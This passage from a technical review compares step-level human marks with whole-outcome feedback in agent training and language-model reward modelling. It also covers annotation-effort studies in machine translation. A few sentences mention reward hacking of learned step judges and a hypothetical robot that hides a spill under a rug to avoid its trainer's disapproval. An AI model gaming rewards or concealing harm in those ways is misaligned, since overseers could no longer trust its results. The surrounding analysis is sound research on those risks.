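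The noise parameters control how much one mark can affect the loss. With ε⁻ at 0.2, avoiding the doorway lowers the loss by 0.36 instead of 0.69. With ε⁻ at 0.5, a bad mark has no effect, because the algorithm treats the marked action as just as likely to be acceptable as an unmarked one. Judah and colleagues set ε⁻ to 0, so the algorithm treats every bad mark as correct. If the policy is almost certain to take an action that the user has wrongly marked bad, A is close to zero and the loss becomes so large that this one mark can outweigh many correct ones.

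A second mechanism provides some protection. The algorithm combines the marks with what the agent has learned from practice by maximising

J = λ · U − (1 − λ) · L

where U is the estimated reward from practice and L is the loss from the marks. At λ = 0 the agent learns only from the marks, and at λ = 1 only from practice. The algorithm tries 11 values between 0 and 1, runs each resulting policy in the game and keeps the one that earns the most reward. If a user's marks make the agent fight badly, the algorithm can give them less weight or ignore them.

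This check works only if the reward function covers the harm. In Wargus it does, because soldiers earn reward for damaging the enemy and lose reward for taking damage. The bucket robot's reward function has no term for floods, so if the doorway is the quickest place to leave the bucket, the check would favour a policy that ignores the trainer's correct mark.

### A few dozen marks against 500 battles

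Each user trained two versions of the agent on different maps. One learned only from marks, in a 30-minute session, and the other also practised between rounds of marking, in a 60-minute session. The score is the number of hit points the winning side has left, and it is negative if the agent loses. The table shows how many of the ten users reached each score.

| Score reached | Marks only | Marks and practice |
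|---|---|---|
| −50 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 9 | 6 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

In one session, most users trained an agent that scored higher than one that learned without any marks. The agent without marks scored −7.4 on one map and about 12 on the other after 500 practice battles, which took far longer than the users had.

Judah and colleagues then reanalysed the marks of the four users who did best and worst on each map with the combined version. They gave the agent 100 practice battles and averaged the results over five runs.

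| User | Map | Number of marks | Score before practice | Score after practice | Score after practice without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 33 | 160 | 161 | −79 |
| 3 | 1 | 115 | −96 | 93 | −79 |
| 1 | 2 | 36 | 21 | 88 | −34 |
| 2 | 2 | 91 | 64 | 119 | −34 |

User 4 achieved the highest score with the fewest marks. On the same map, user 3 gave more than three times as many marks, but the resulting agent was a losing one until it had practised. Evidently, which actions people mark and how well they judge them can matter more than how many they mark.

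More marks from the same user usually helped. In one exception, the agent's score before practice fell from −86 to −130 when it received 75% of user 3's marks instead of 50%. Judah and colleagues suspect that some of the added marks were wrong. With enough practice, the agent did better with the larger set. Their figures contain a second exception, although they describe the first as the only one. With only the first quarter of user 2's marks, the agent scored −83 after practice, worse than the −34 it reached with no marks.

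In the reanalysis, practice improved every user's result, but in the live sessions people did slightly better without it. They had to wait three to seven minutes for each practice period to end. Most gave nearly twice as many marks to the version that learned only from marks, where they could see the effect almost immediately. After some practice periods, the agent performed worse and seemed to have ignored earlier marks. This frustrated users, which Judah and colleagues think probably lowered the quality of later marks. They suggest that trainers in real use could check in occasionally instead of waiting.

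### Looking for a direct comparison

Neither Sophie's Kitchen nor the Wargus study isolates the value of the marks. Sophie's algorithm did not use the clicks. In Wargus, the agent without marks also had no human judgements, so the gain could come from the judgements, the corrections or the marks. A direct test would give two agents the same human disapprovals, one with the marks and one without, and compare what they learn. Apart from EXPAND's human study, which is mainly about effort, such a test is hard to find in work up to 2026.

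The nearest match is an experiment in which people watched pairs of runs and said which run they preferred. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) recruited people online to train a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without disturbing three people on the way. Twenty participants gave only preferences. Another 20 could also write down their reasons, and did so for about 61% of their preferences. Each person judged 20 pairs of videos, and both groups started from the same set of pairs.

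A language model turned each written reason into a feature, such as distance to people, and a positive or negative judgement. A program then searched the preferred run for the stretch where that feature was highest or lowest. If someone preferred a run but complained that the robot had come too close, the program would mark the moment when the robot was closest as bad. The robot trained with these marks reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the one trained on preferences alone.

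The result is encouraging, but the written reasons conveyed what mattered as well as when it happened, and the program chose the moment, not the participant. The language model also made mistakes. Compared with a human reader, it identified the right feature about 86% of the time, and about 12% of the features it reported were ones the participant had not mentioned. A delayed cause would be even harder to find, because if the bucket trainer wrote "there was water on the floor", a search for the moment with the most water would find the flood, not step 3.

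Other papers cover parts of the comparison. *POLITE* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) also combines preferences with highlights, so the trainer again starts by choosing between runs. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets a trainer mark the timesteps behind a preference and reports faster learning, but the trainer is simulated. In *TraCeS* (2025), a real person judged single runs, labelling each by whether a simulated running robot fell over within 150 steps. The algorithm had to infer which steps were responsible, and the experiment had no condition in which the person marked them.

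A test without human trainers suggests when marks should help. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), agents revised a robot's policy after it failed, and some received feedback on intermediate steps as well as on the outcome. When the task was hanging up a tool, an agent with only one piece of feedback per episode kept changing the final reaching movement, although the failure had an earlier cause, and succeeded in 7% of new trials. Feedback per episode was enough for 90% success in packing syringes, where a syringe's final position showed what had gone wrong. Feedback on each skill helped agents trace failures to their causes, but more detailed feedback on individual movements missed mistakes in perception, which involve no movement.

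## Language-model training: labels on steps compared with labels on whole answers

Language-model training provides the closest substitute for the direct comparison that is missing for agents with human trainers. A model that solves a maths problem in writing produces a series of steps. A person can judge the final answer (outcome supervision) or each step (process supervision). If we treat the problem and the steps so far as the state, and the next step as the action, labelling a faulty step is the same as marking a timestep.

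### How a label trains a reward model

Researchers usually use the labels to train a second language model, called a reward model, to score new solutions. They then either pick the highest-scoring of many solutions written by the solver, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

A process reward model learns from step labels. For a solution of T steps, let cₜ be 1 if step t is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let pₜ be the probability of "correct" that the model gives after reading everything up to that step. Training reduces the loss

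L = −(1/T) · Σₜ [cₜ · log pₜ + (1 − cₜ) · log(1 − pₜ)]

*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives this loss, though its printed formula has an extra sigmoid in the second term, presumably by mistake. An outcome reward model learns from the final answer alone. One common version uses the same loss but gives every step the final answer's label.

Suppose a model is asked what 12 pens cost if they come in packs of three at £2 a pack. It writes "12 / 3 = 4 packs", then "4 × 2 = 6", then "The pens cost £6". The step labels are 1, 0, 0 and the answer labels are 0, 0, 0. If the reward model gives every step a score of 90%, training on the step labels raises the first score slightly and lowers the other two. Training on the answer labels lowers all three equally, including the score of the correct division.

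Other solutions partly correct this, because the division also appears in some that end with £8. Its score eventually settles near the share of solutions containing it that end correctly. The outcome reward model therefore estimates the chance that a partial solution will end correctly, much like the value V in the earlier sections, while the process reward model estimates whether everything so far is right.

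### Grade-school maths in 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers then labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. At first the annotators also had to correct the faulty step, but the researchers dropped this requirement because they found it hard to specify the task precisely enough.

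The marked set contained 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels in all. The outcome reward model learned from about 680,000 solutions, 96 per problem. A program labeled each of these by comparing its final answer with the reference answer.

The table gives error rates in percent. The last column covers only solutions with a correct final answer and shows how often human raters found a faulty step in them.

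| How the solver learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Practised, keeping solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitated written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitated written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
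| Imitation, then reinforcement from process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Uesato and colleagues conclude that final-answer labels are enough for correct answers, but that sound reasoning requires process supervision or a reward model that imitates it. The evidence for the claim about reasoning comes mainly from the first two rows, where "process" means copying whole written solutions. The comparison that resembles marking is the one between the two reward models, and the differences there are tiny. The ratings of faulty steps are also noisy. The 3.5% figure could range from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether both raters had to find a mistake or only one.

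The process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model, because 1,560 solutions with labeled steps were too few to train it from scratch. Its result therefore shows the effect of adding a small number of step labels to a large number of answer labels, not how the two kinds of label compare in equal amounts.

Step labels may have added little to what the outcome reward model had already learned. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model learned to check steps without step labels because recognising a correct step is easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

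### Competition maths in 2023

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) reported better results with step labels. The study, done at OpenAI, used a harder set of problems, MATH, and large models fine-tuned from GPT-4. Hired labellers provided about 800,000 step labels, which OpenAI released as PRM800K.

Lightman and colleagues used the labels only up to the first incorrect step. Both reward models therefore get the same information from a correct solution. When a solution is incorrect, the only difference is that the process reward model also gets a mark showing where the first mistake is. Lightman and colleagues argue that the two kinds of label also take similar human effort, at least without an answer key, because a person has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong.

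Each reward model then picked one of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The process reward model's choice was right for 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model's for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

Confounds in these large-scale results could favor either method. The outcome reward model had over ten times as much training data, and the two training sets shared no solutions. The step labels came from solutions chosen to be instructive, most of which were convincing but had wrong answers. The answer check also marked solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

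Lightman and colleagues removed these confounds in a smaller experiment, but used a large process reward model instead of human labellers. The model labelled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and small reward models were trained on identical solutions with different labels. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Labelling each whole solution with the large model came second, clearly ahead of automatically checking the final answer. Part of the advantage of step labels over answer checking therefore comes from rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the rest comes from identifying where the mistake is.

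The large model here is a simulated trainer, and its mistakes may not resemble a person's. In the same setting, the researchers estimated that labelling a set made up mostly of convincing wrong solutions, instead of a random selection, made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The two comparisons conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lightman and colleagues point out that in their curves, a few step labels perform about as well as many answer labels, as happened on GSM8K. Step labels perform better when there are as many of them as answer labels.

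The difficulty of a problem also affects how much information a label carries. Suppose 90% of a solver's attempts at a hard problem are wrong. Learning that one more is wrong provides about 0.15 bits, compared with 1 bit from a coin toss. If each attempt has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be at any of them, learning where it is adds 3.3 bits. The theorems on yes-or-no labels also predict that a label on a long stretch provides little information when it is nearly always the same.

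Neither result settles how useful step labels are for training the solver itself. Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues did train the solver with reward-model scores, but the source of the labels made no clear difference.

### When a program can check the answer

Later systems showed that a solver can learn to reason well without step labels. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason by rewarding answers that passed automatic checks. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why the company gave up early in the project on process reward models, which are learned judges of individual steps. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one is correct. A learned judge also invites reward hacking, in which the solver raises its score without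 improving, and needs repeated retraining.

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several solutions to the same problem. The advantage of solution i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every step of a wrong solution receives the same −0.58, including the correct steps before the mistake. If all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the solver learns nothing from the problem.

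Step scores can fill these gaps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites experiments in which adding step scores to automatic checks raised accuracy in maths. ARBOR, one of the methods it covers, adds them for search agents when the outcomes give no signal. Other methods add them only when the final answer is correct, so that a solver cannot earn reward for elegant steps towards a wrong answer.

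Such limits are necessary because the step scores come from a learned model. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that solvers trained only on these scores reached near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a reward model may score fluent reasoning highly even when it ends in a wrong answer. The paper therefore makes the process bonus depend on the outcome.

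When answers can be checked, step labels can still help as a supplement to those checks. Answer checks can also teach some of what step labels were meant to teach. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to examine each step before it predicts whether the answer is right. Only the final prediction is rewarded, but the model also became better at judging the steps.

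### Labels without labellers

Since 800,000 human labels are expensive, most later work tries to avoid them. The usual substitute is Monte Carlo estimation. A program takes a solution up to a given step, has a model finish it several times and counts how many of the completions reach the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) speeds this up by using binary search to find the first error, which takes about four tests for a 12-step solution. Other work asks a language model to judge each step directly.

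At Alibaba, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared the three kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). All the process reward models in the table have about 7 billion parameters. The error-finding score combines a model's accuracy at finding the first mistake in flawed solutions with its accuracy at recognizing solutions that have no mistakes. The last column gives the percentage of right answers when the reward model picks one solution out of eight.

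| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error | Picking an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data, and worst for picking answers. The ranking for picking answers means little, since the three kinds of label differ by one point and a majority vote without any reward model scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues note that solvers often reach right answers through faulty steps, particularly on hard problems. A reward model that detects these faults gives such solutions a low score, which hurts its result when only the final answer is graded.

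Monte Carlo labels can mark correct steps as wrong and incorrect steps as right. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) explains that a weak solver may fail to reach the right answer from a correct step, while a solver that checks its own work may still reach it from an incorrect one. Labelling nearly a million steps this way took about 23,000 hours on A100 processors, or some 80 seconds per step.

Automated labels can produce better results than human labels, however. Zhang and colleagues kept only the roughly 40% of solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo estimate agreed on where the error was. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger collection filtered on the same principle, scored 73.5 for finding errors. Labels on which two flawed labellers agree can therefore be more useful for training than the labels from either one alone.

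A 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model from the same work picked right answers almost as often as the process reward model of that size (68.9% against 69.3%), but it scored 38.9 for finding errors, against the process reward model's 78.3. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is loose, but the size of the second gap suggests that step labels mainly improve a model's ability to find where a solution went wrong.

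### Long tasks with tools

An agent that searches the web, calls programs and edits files is more like the cleaning robot than a maths solver is. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, nearly all the work on step-level rewards is about obtaining them without human labels, so the evidence is about marks that a program or a model places.

*DRACO* (2026) comes closest to disapproval with a pointer. A judge model assesses each run against a list of criteria and attributes each assessment to particular steps. This replaces a signal of whether the agent succeeded, which the agents don't receive. The algorithm shifts the credit for the run towards those steps without changing the total. In the earlier notation, the judge supplies both h and p.

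This method raised task completion on AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps, by 15.9 points. It also matched or beat an agent that learned from automatic success checks with the same budget. When the researchers removed parts of the method, they found that credit for individual steps mattered most. They say the main difficulty is vague criteria, because a judge cannot tie a general complaint to a step.

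Other methods score steps from information already in the run. *TRACE* (2026), which requires a known correct answer, measures how much each tool call makes that answer more predictable to a fixed language model. It keeps the final result as the main reward. *AttnSR* (2026) derives its step rewards from the agent's attention patterns, and its results suggest a larger benefit on long, complex tasks than on short ones. This fits the pattern from maths, where a mark helped more when the plain verdict gave little information.

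*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites a benchmark in which process reward models did worse than general language models on problems unlike those the reward models were trained on. The paper therefore uses a general model, without further training, to judge each step.

### From a wrong sum to a bucket

The line "4 × 2 = 6" is wrong whatever comes next, and the annotators in 2022 could check it against the previous line and a reference solution. Cleaning a flat has no reference solution, and nothing before step 3 makes it wrong to set a bucket down in a doorway. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this as a general difference: the correctness of an agent's single action is not clear-cut, and people have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. *PBSD* (2026) adds that in long tasks with tools, an action's relevance often becomes clear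 only in hindsight.

Uesato and colleagues told their annotators that a major mistake is a step that contains false information, or one that must be undone before the correct solution is reachable. An annotator who applied this definition strictly would approve step 3, because placing the bucket there states nothing false and doesn't have to be undone. If the door knocks the bucket over 60% of the time, the robot can still finish with a dry floor 40% of the time without moving it.

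Monte Carlo labels would fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by labelling a step correct if any of eight completions from it succeeded. All eight runs from the doorway would end in a flood with probability 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, so this rule would label the bucket step correct more than 98% of the time. The rule suits maths because a real error usually prevents a right answer, whereas a careless action usually only makes harm more likely.

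Comparing success rates before and after each step, which estimates the step's advantage, works better in principle. In the earlier advantage example, putting the bucket in the doorway lowers the chance of a dry floor from 70% to 40%. With eight runs from each point, random variation in the difference is about 24 percentage points, nearly as large as the 30-point drop. With 20 runs from each point, the variation falls to about 15 points, which is small enough to detect the drop fairly often. A 12-step episode would then need about 240 runs.

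Engineers can sometimes do this with a software agent, because they can restore a saved copy of its environment and let it continue many times. They cannot do so if the step sent an email or changed someone else's system. With a robot in a real flat, each run may cause another flood. A person who can trace the water back to the bucket is more valuable here than in maths, and their labels are harder to replace.

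The trainer also labels steps differently from the labellers in maths. Uesato and colleagues note that someone evaluating intermediate steps may judge the steps themselves or defer to their results. They favour process supervision partly because an agent gains nothing from tampering with results if its reward never depends on them. A trainer who marks step 3 after finding the water labels a step, but the label still depends on a result. If the robot pushes a rug over the puddle before the trainer comes in, the trainer marks nothing, so learning from the trainer's disapproval would favour robots that hide the water.

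## Measurements of the effort that marking takes

While a trainer traces the water back to the bucket, they can't judge anything else the robot does. Marking therefore takes time that the trainer could have spent giving other judgements. Researchers have rarely measured this tradeoff with people training agents, but a trial of EXPAND, which learns from boxes on images, provides one estimate.

### Thirty minutes of Enduro

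Guan and colleagues had three graduate students train agents on the driving game Enduro. After every tenth episode, the trainer had about five minutes to replay a recorded run and judge its actions, up to 30 minutes in total. Trainers pressed one key for "good" and another for "bad". With EXPAND, they also used boxes to mark which objects mattered. On average they gave 2,405 judgements without boxes and 2,026 with them, about 16% fewer, but the agent trained with boxes still did clearly better.

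Because the trainers had equal time, this result already accounts for the time spent on the boxes. However, it comes from three runs per method in a single game. A detector also outlined the lanes and cars, so trainers mainly deselected objects that didn't matter. Drawing each box by hand would probably take much longer.

The trial may also have counted labelled frames instead of key presses, since 2,405 judgements in 30 minutes is one every 0.75 seconds, and EXPAND spreads each judgement over 1.8 seconds of video. At ten frames a second, for example, one key press would label 18 frames, so about 134 presses would account for all 2,405 judgements. In that case, the trial would show that trainers covered nearly as much video with boxes as without, which is still useful to know, but it would not show that adding a box takes a fraction of a second.

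The trainers also seldom had to search for an earlier cause, because a collision in Enduro usually follows the bad steering within moments.

### Marking errors in translations

Better timing data comes from machine translation, where researchers pay people to find errors in a program's output. A translation is a sequence of words, so marking a wrong word resembles marking a wrong step.

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten students, most of them studying translation or interpreting, work on English-to-German machine translations of TED talks. Each student marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between marking and correcting for a further 100. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one.

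Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the translation system on about 1,040 sentences of each kind. For the marked sentences, training increased

Σₜ δₜ · log p(yₜ)

where p(yₜ) is the probability that the system gives to word t after the words before it. The weight δₜ is −0.5 for a marked word and +0.5 for an unmarked one, so a mark lowers the probability of one word without penalising the rest of the sentence. The table shows how much editing the system's translations then needed to match a reference translation. Lower is better.

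| Training data | Edit rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original system) | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 57.4 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 |
| Marks | 57.4 |
| Marks reduced to one weight per sentence | 57.6 |
| Random marks | 58.1 |

One fifth of the corrections took about as much effort as all the marks. For that effort, marks improved the system by 1.2 points and corrections by 0.7.

But most of the improvement did not depend on where the marks were. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the marks in each sentence with a single weight based on the share of words marked, the system still improved by 1.0 points. Random marks improved it by only 0.5 points, but each word had a 50% chance of being marked, so the marks also carried no information about how bad each sentence was. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that scoring against reference translations made the methods look more alike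 than they were.

The marks were also less consistent than the corrections. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between annotators was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections. When the same person annotated a sentence twice, agreement was 0.52 for marks and 0.82 for corrections. These figures compare only the share of words marked, so two people who each mark one word in ten count as agreeing perfectly even if they chose different words. Agreement about the location of errors may therefore be lower.

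When the students could choose between marking and correcting, they marked 62% of the sentences. Yet 60% of the students said they generally preferred correcting, even though marking was faster and so earned them more per hour. One complaint was that they could not mark a missing word. A robot's trainer has the same difficulty when the mistake is a failure to act, such as leaving a door unlatched.

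### What a quick mark leaves out

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) timed two schemes for marking errors. In the simpler one, annotators highlight each error, call it minor or major, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. In the fuller one, they also label the type of each error, and the score is calculated from their marks. The annotators' median times per passage averaged 34 seconds with the simpler scheme and 49 with the fuller one. With all annotators pooled, the medians were 29 and 38 seconds.

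Both schemes ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as an independent, high-quality evaluation about 95% of the time. Scores without marks did worse, though they came from an earlier campaign with different annotators. Kocmi and colleagues have no times for those scores, so they could not measure how much longer marking takes than scoring alone. They estimate that the fuller scheme can cost up to ten times as much per passage, partly because trained experts can charge twice as much.

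Scores from two groups of annotators correlated at 0.48 under the simpler scheme and 0.28 under the fuller one, but the two groups used different interfaces for the fuller scheme. When annotators repeated the fuller scheme after two months, their new marks overlapped their old ones in only about 29% of cases.

To test annotators' attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Under the simpler scheme, annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but marked the damage only 56% of the time. Under the fuller scheme, where only marks affect the score, they marked it 76% of the time. People seem to often skip the mark when they can express their disapproval with the score.

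Some interfaces treat anything left unmarked as correct. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), every word counts as correct until the annotator clicks on it, and the instructions ask for as few marks as possible. This saves effort, but the system then learns that every error the annotator skipped was correct.

Short marking times can also mean that people didn't look carefully. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares annotators from the annual campaign of WMT, a machine-translation conference, with better-qualified annotators in a nearly identical setup. The WMT annotators took a median of 34 seconds per passage and found 0.65 errors on average, while the better-qualified group took about 2.5 minutes and found 3.34. Dividing time by errors gives roughly 52 seconds per error for the WMT annotators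 and 44 for the other group, so the faster annotators were no more efficient at finding errors. Trainers who mark quickly may likewise be overlooking causes.

These times probably don't apply to agent training. A translator sees the whole sentence at once and can usually recognise a wrong word, but a robot's trainer has to replay the recording to find an action whose bad effect came later. Correcting a robot may not take five times as long as marking its mistakes, either. In a gridworld like ARC's, the trainer could demonstrate the right action by pressing an arrow key, which is much easier than rewriting a sentence. The finding that people place marks unreliably is more likely to apply, because a robot's mistakes are harder to find.

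### Searching, pressing and drawing

People who mark errors in translations spend much of their time looking for them. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that the time per passage under the simpler scheme correlated at 0.19 with the number of words but only 0.04 with the number of errors marked. Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that reading takes more time than clicking.

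Replaying the bucket episode takes 12 seconds at normal speed. If the robot had worked for eight hours, the trainer would have 28,800 steps to search. A trainer who can jump to any point in the recording can check whether the bucket is already in the doorway halfway through, then halve the remaining stretch, and so on, which takes about 15 checks. This works only if the trainer already suspects the bucket and the robot left it in place after putting it down.

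A trainer who presses a button while the robot works doesn't have to search the trajectory afterward. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with ARC, which needs an interface for displaying a trajectory and marking where to cut it. In the paper's method, CEILing, every step counts as good until the trainer presses a button, and the steps that follow count as bad until the next press. The robot learns from the good steps and ignores the bad ones.

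A live press is easy but imprecise. In a study with 12 participants, every method began with ten demonstrations. Robots then trained only with presses succeeded in 32% to 81% of tests, depending on the task, which was just 3 to 16 percentage points better than robots trained on the demonstrations alone. Adding corrections raised success to at least 90% on every task. Chisari and colleagues think small timing errors contributed to the poor results of presses alone. Their robot acts 20 times a second, so a press half a second late leaves ten bad steps labelled as good. A press at step 12 of the bucket episode would also leave step 3 labelled as good.

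Mental effort matters as well as time. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people how an agent should play Mario. Participants first explained the game freely. They then named an action for each object from memory, in a set form of words. Finally, they filled in a survey that listed the actions and showed pictures of the objects.

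The set form raised the number of usable sentences from 19 to 27, but almost all the advice was "jump", and an agent that only jumps on the spot eventually loses. The survey produced more varied advice. It also reminded people of chasms, the most common cause of death in the game, which nobody had mentioned in the free explanations. Krening and colleagues blame the poor advice on mental load, but they inferred this load and did not measure it, and everyone used the formats in the same order. The participants were also giving advice in advance, not marking the cause of something they disapproved of.

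Still, the result is a reason to let trainers pick an object from pictures instead of recalling and describing it. But a list can lead people to guess. Participants gave advice for every object in the survey, including some they had never encountered, although Krening and colleagues had told them they could leave blanks. A trainer given a complete list of possible actions may likewise mark one without knowing which one was responsible.

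Selecting a mark is also easier than drawing one. In Zouhar and colleagues' interface, annotators could change the severity of an existing mark with a click, but to move it they had to delete it and make a new one. Zouhar and colleagues suggest telling annotators to leave marks alone if they are roughly in the right place. For an agent's trainer, this would mean accepting a mark on steps 2 to 4 rather than narrowing it to step 3.

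### Equal time budgets

None of these studies includes the following calculation, and its figures for the bucket are invented. Suppose a plain judgement takes t seconds and a marked one takes k times as long. In T seconds, a trainer can give T/t plain judgements or T/(k·t) marked ones. If the agent learns as much from one marked judgement as from m plain ones, marking is the better use of the time when

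m > k

In the Enduro trial, k was 2,405/2,026, or about 1.19, so the agent had to learn at least 19% more from a judgement with boxes than from one without. With a simulated trainer, EXPAND needed a third fewer steps on Enduro than DQN-TAMER. If the boxes caused the whole difference, m would be about 1.5, well above 1.19, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

Misplaced marks raise the requirement. If 30% of marked judgements teach the agent nothing, each correct one must be worth 1.19/0.7, or about 1.7, plain judgements. If each misplaced mark also cancels a correct one, the figure is 1.19/0.4, or about 3.

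In the bucket example, if it takes one second to press "bad" and 30 seconds to press it, replay the run and mark step 3, the trainer still can't use those 30 seconds to give 30 plain judgements about floods, because each one requires another flood. If mopping up takes ten minutes, a judgement takes 601 seconds in total without a mark and 630 with one. A marked judgement therefore has to teach only about 5% more than a plain one to be worth the extra time.

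| What the comparison includes | Plain judgement | Marked judgement | How much more a marked one must teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro, training time | 0.75 s | 0.89 s | 1.19 times as much |
| Bucket, feedback only | 1 s | 30 s | 30 times as much |
| Bucket, feedback and mopping | 601 s | 630 s | 1.05 times as much |

The calculation to use depends on whether the trainer is short of time or wants to avoid further failures. In a simulator, failures do no damage and the agent can produce as many as the trainer is willing to watch, so slow marks are hard to justify. In a real flat, even a slow mark can be worthwhile if it prevents another flood.

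### Asking for fewer marks

A trainer doesn't need to mark every disapproval, because a delay window can find the action if the trainer objects as soon as the robot does something wrong. If 4 out of 20 disapprovals concern delayed harm, then with the invented times above, marking all 20 takes 600 seconds, while marking only those four takes 136. The trainer could signal a delayed cause with a second button that means "something earlier". Or the robot could ask for a mark when a disapproval contradicts earlier feedback, for example when the trainer has always approved of table-wiping but now objects during it.

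Zouhar and colleagues tested a similar saving in translation. A program based on the language model GPT-4 first looked for errors and found none in about 24% of the passages. Giving these passages a perfect score without human review changed only one of the comparisons between translation systems. But when annotators did review such passages, they added at least one error in 12% of them. Missing these errors hardly affects an average score, but if a robot skips the wrong question, it may never learn about the doorway.

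### Suggesting a mark for confirmation

A program could also propose a suspect step and ask the trainer to confirm it. Zouhar and colleagues tried this with translation errors, letting annotators keep, change or delete the program's suggested marks and add their own. The time per mark fell from 71 to 31 seconds, mostly because there were more than three times as many marks. The time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), reviewing automatic marks took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese-to-English translations and 2% less for English-to-German. The savings may be small because annotators still read the whole passage. A trainer who went straight to the suggested step would save more time but be less likely to notice that the cause lies elsewhere.

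Zouhar and colleagues concluded that annotators had little tendency to accept suggestions blindly. Annotators edited as many suggestions at the end of the task as at the beginning. When the researchers inserted nonsense that the program had not marked, annotators with suggestions marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without.

These tests are better at detecting whether annotators overlook errors the program missed than whether they accept its false alarms. Annotators marked 0.45 errors per passage on their own and 1.63 with suggestions, close to the program's own 1.51. Either they missed most of the errors when working alone, or they accepted many doubtful suggestions. They also agreed more with each other when they had suggestions, but seeing the same suggestions could have caused that. Zouhar and colleagues warn of another bias, because GPT-4's translations ranked first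 when the suggestions came from a program based on GPT-4.

When harm is delayed, most of the suggestions may be wrong. Suppose a program proposes step 3, the true cause, only 10% of the time and otherwise proposes step 9, when the door hits the bucket. The trainer accepts every correct suggestion and half of the wrong ones. In the remaining cases, the trainer searches without help and finds step 3 60% of the time. As a result, 37% of the marks fall on step 3 and 45% on step 9. Without suggestions, the trainer would have marked step 3 60% of the time. The program could reduce this risk by showing its suggestion only after the trainer has chosen a step, but the trainer would then have to do the search that the suggestion was supposed to save.

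## Studies of whether people mark the right cause

The last calculation used a made-up 60% chance of finding step 3. The real chance depends on how well people trace harm to its cause and on how they interpret the question, since a flood can have several causes.

### One flood, three answers

Suppose the robot picked up the full bucket at step 1, carried it to the doorway at step 2 and set it down at step 3. From the table, it would have needed one step to get back to the doorway and another to move the bucket. The door opened at step 9. A trainer who looks for "the responsible action" could then have any of these in mind:

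| What the trainer looks for | Step |
|---|---|
| The earliest action without which there would have been no flood | 1, picking up the bucket |
| The action the robot should have known was risky | 3, setting it down in the doorway |
| The last action that could have prevented the flood | 7, wiping the table instead of going back |

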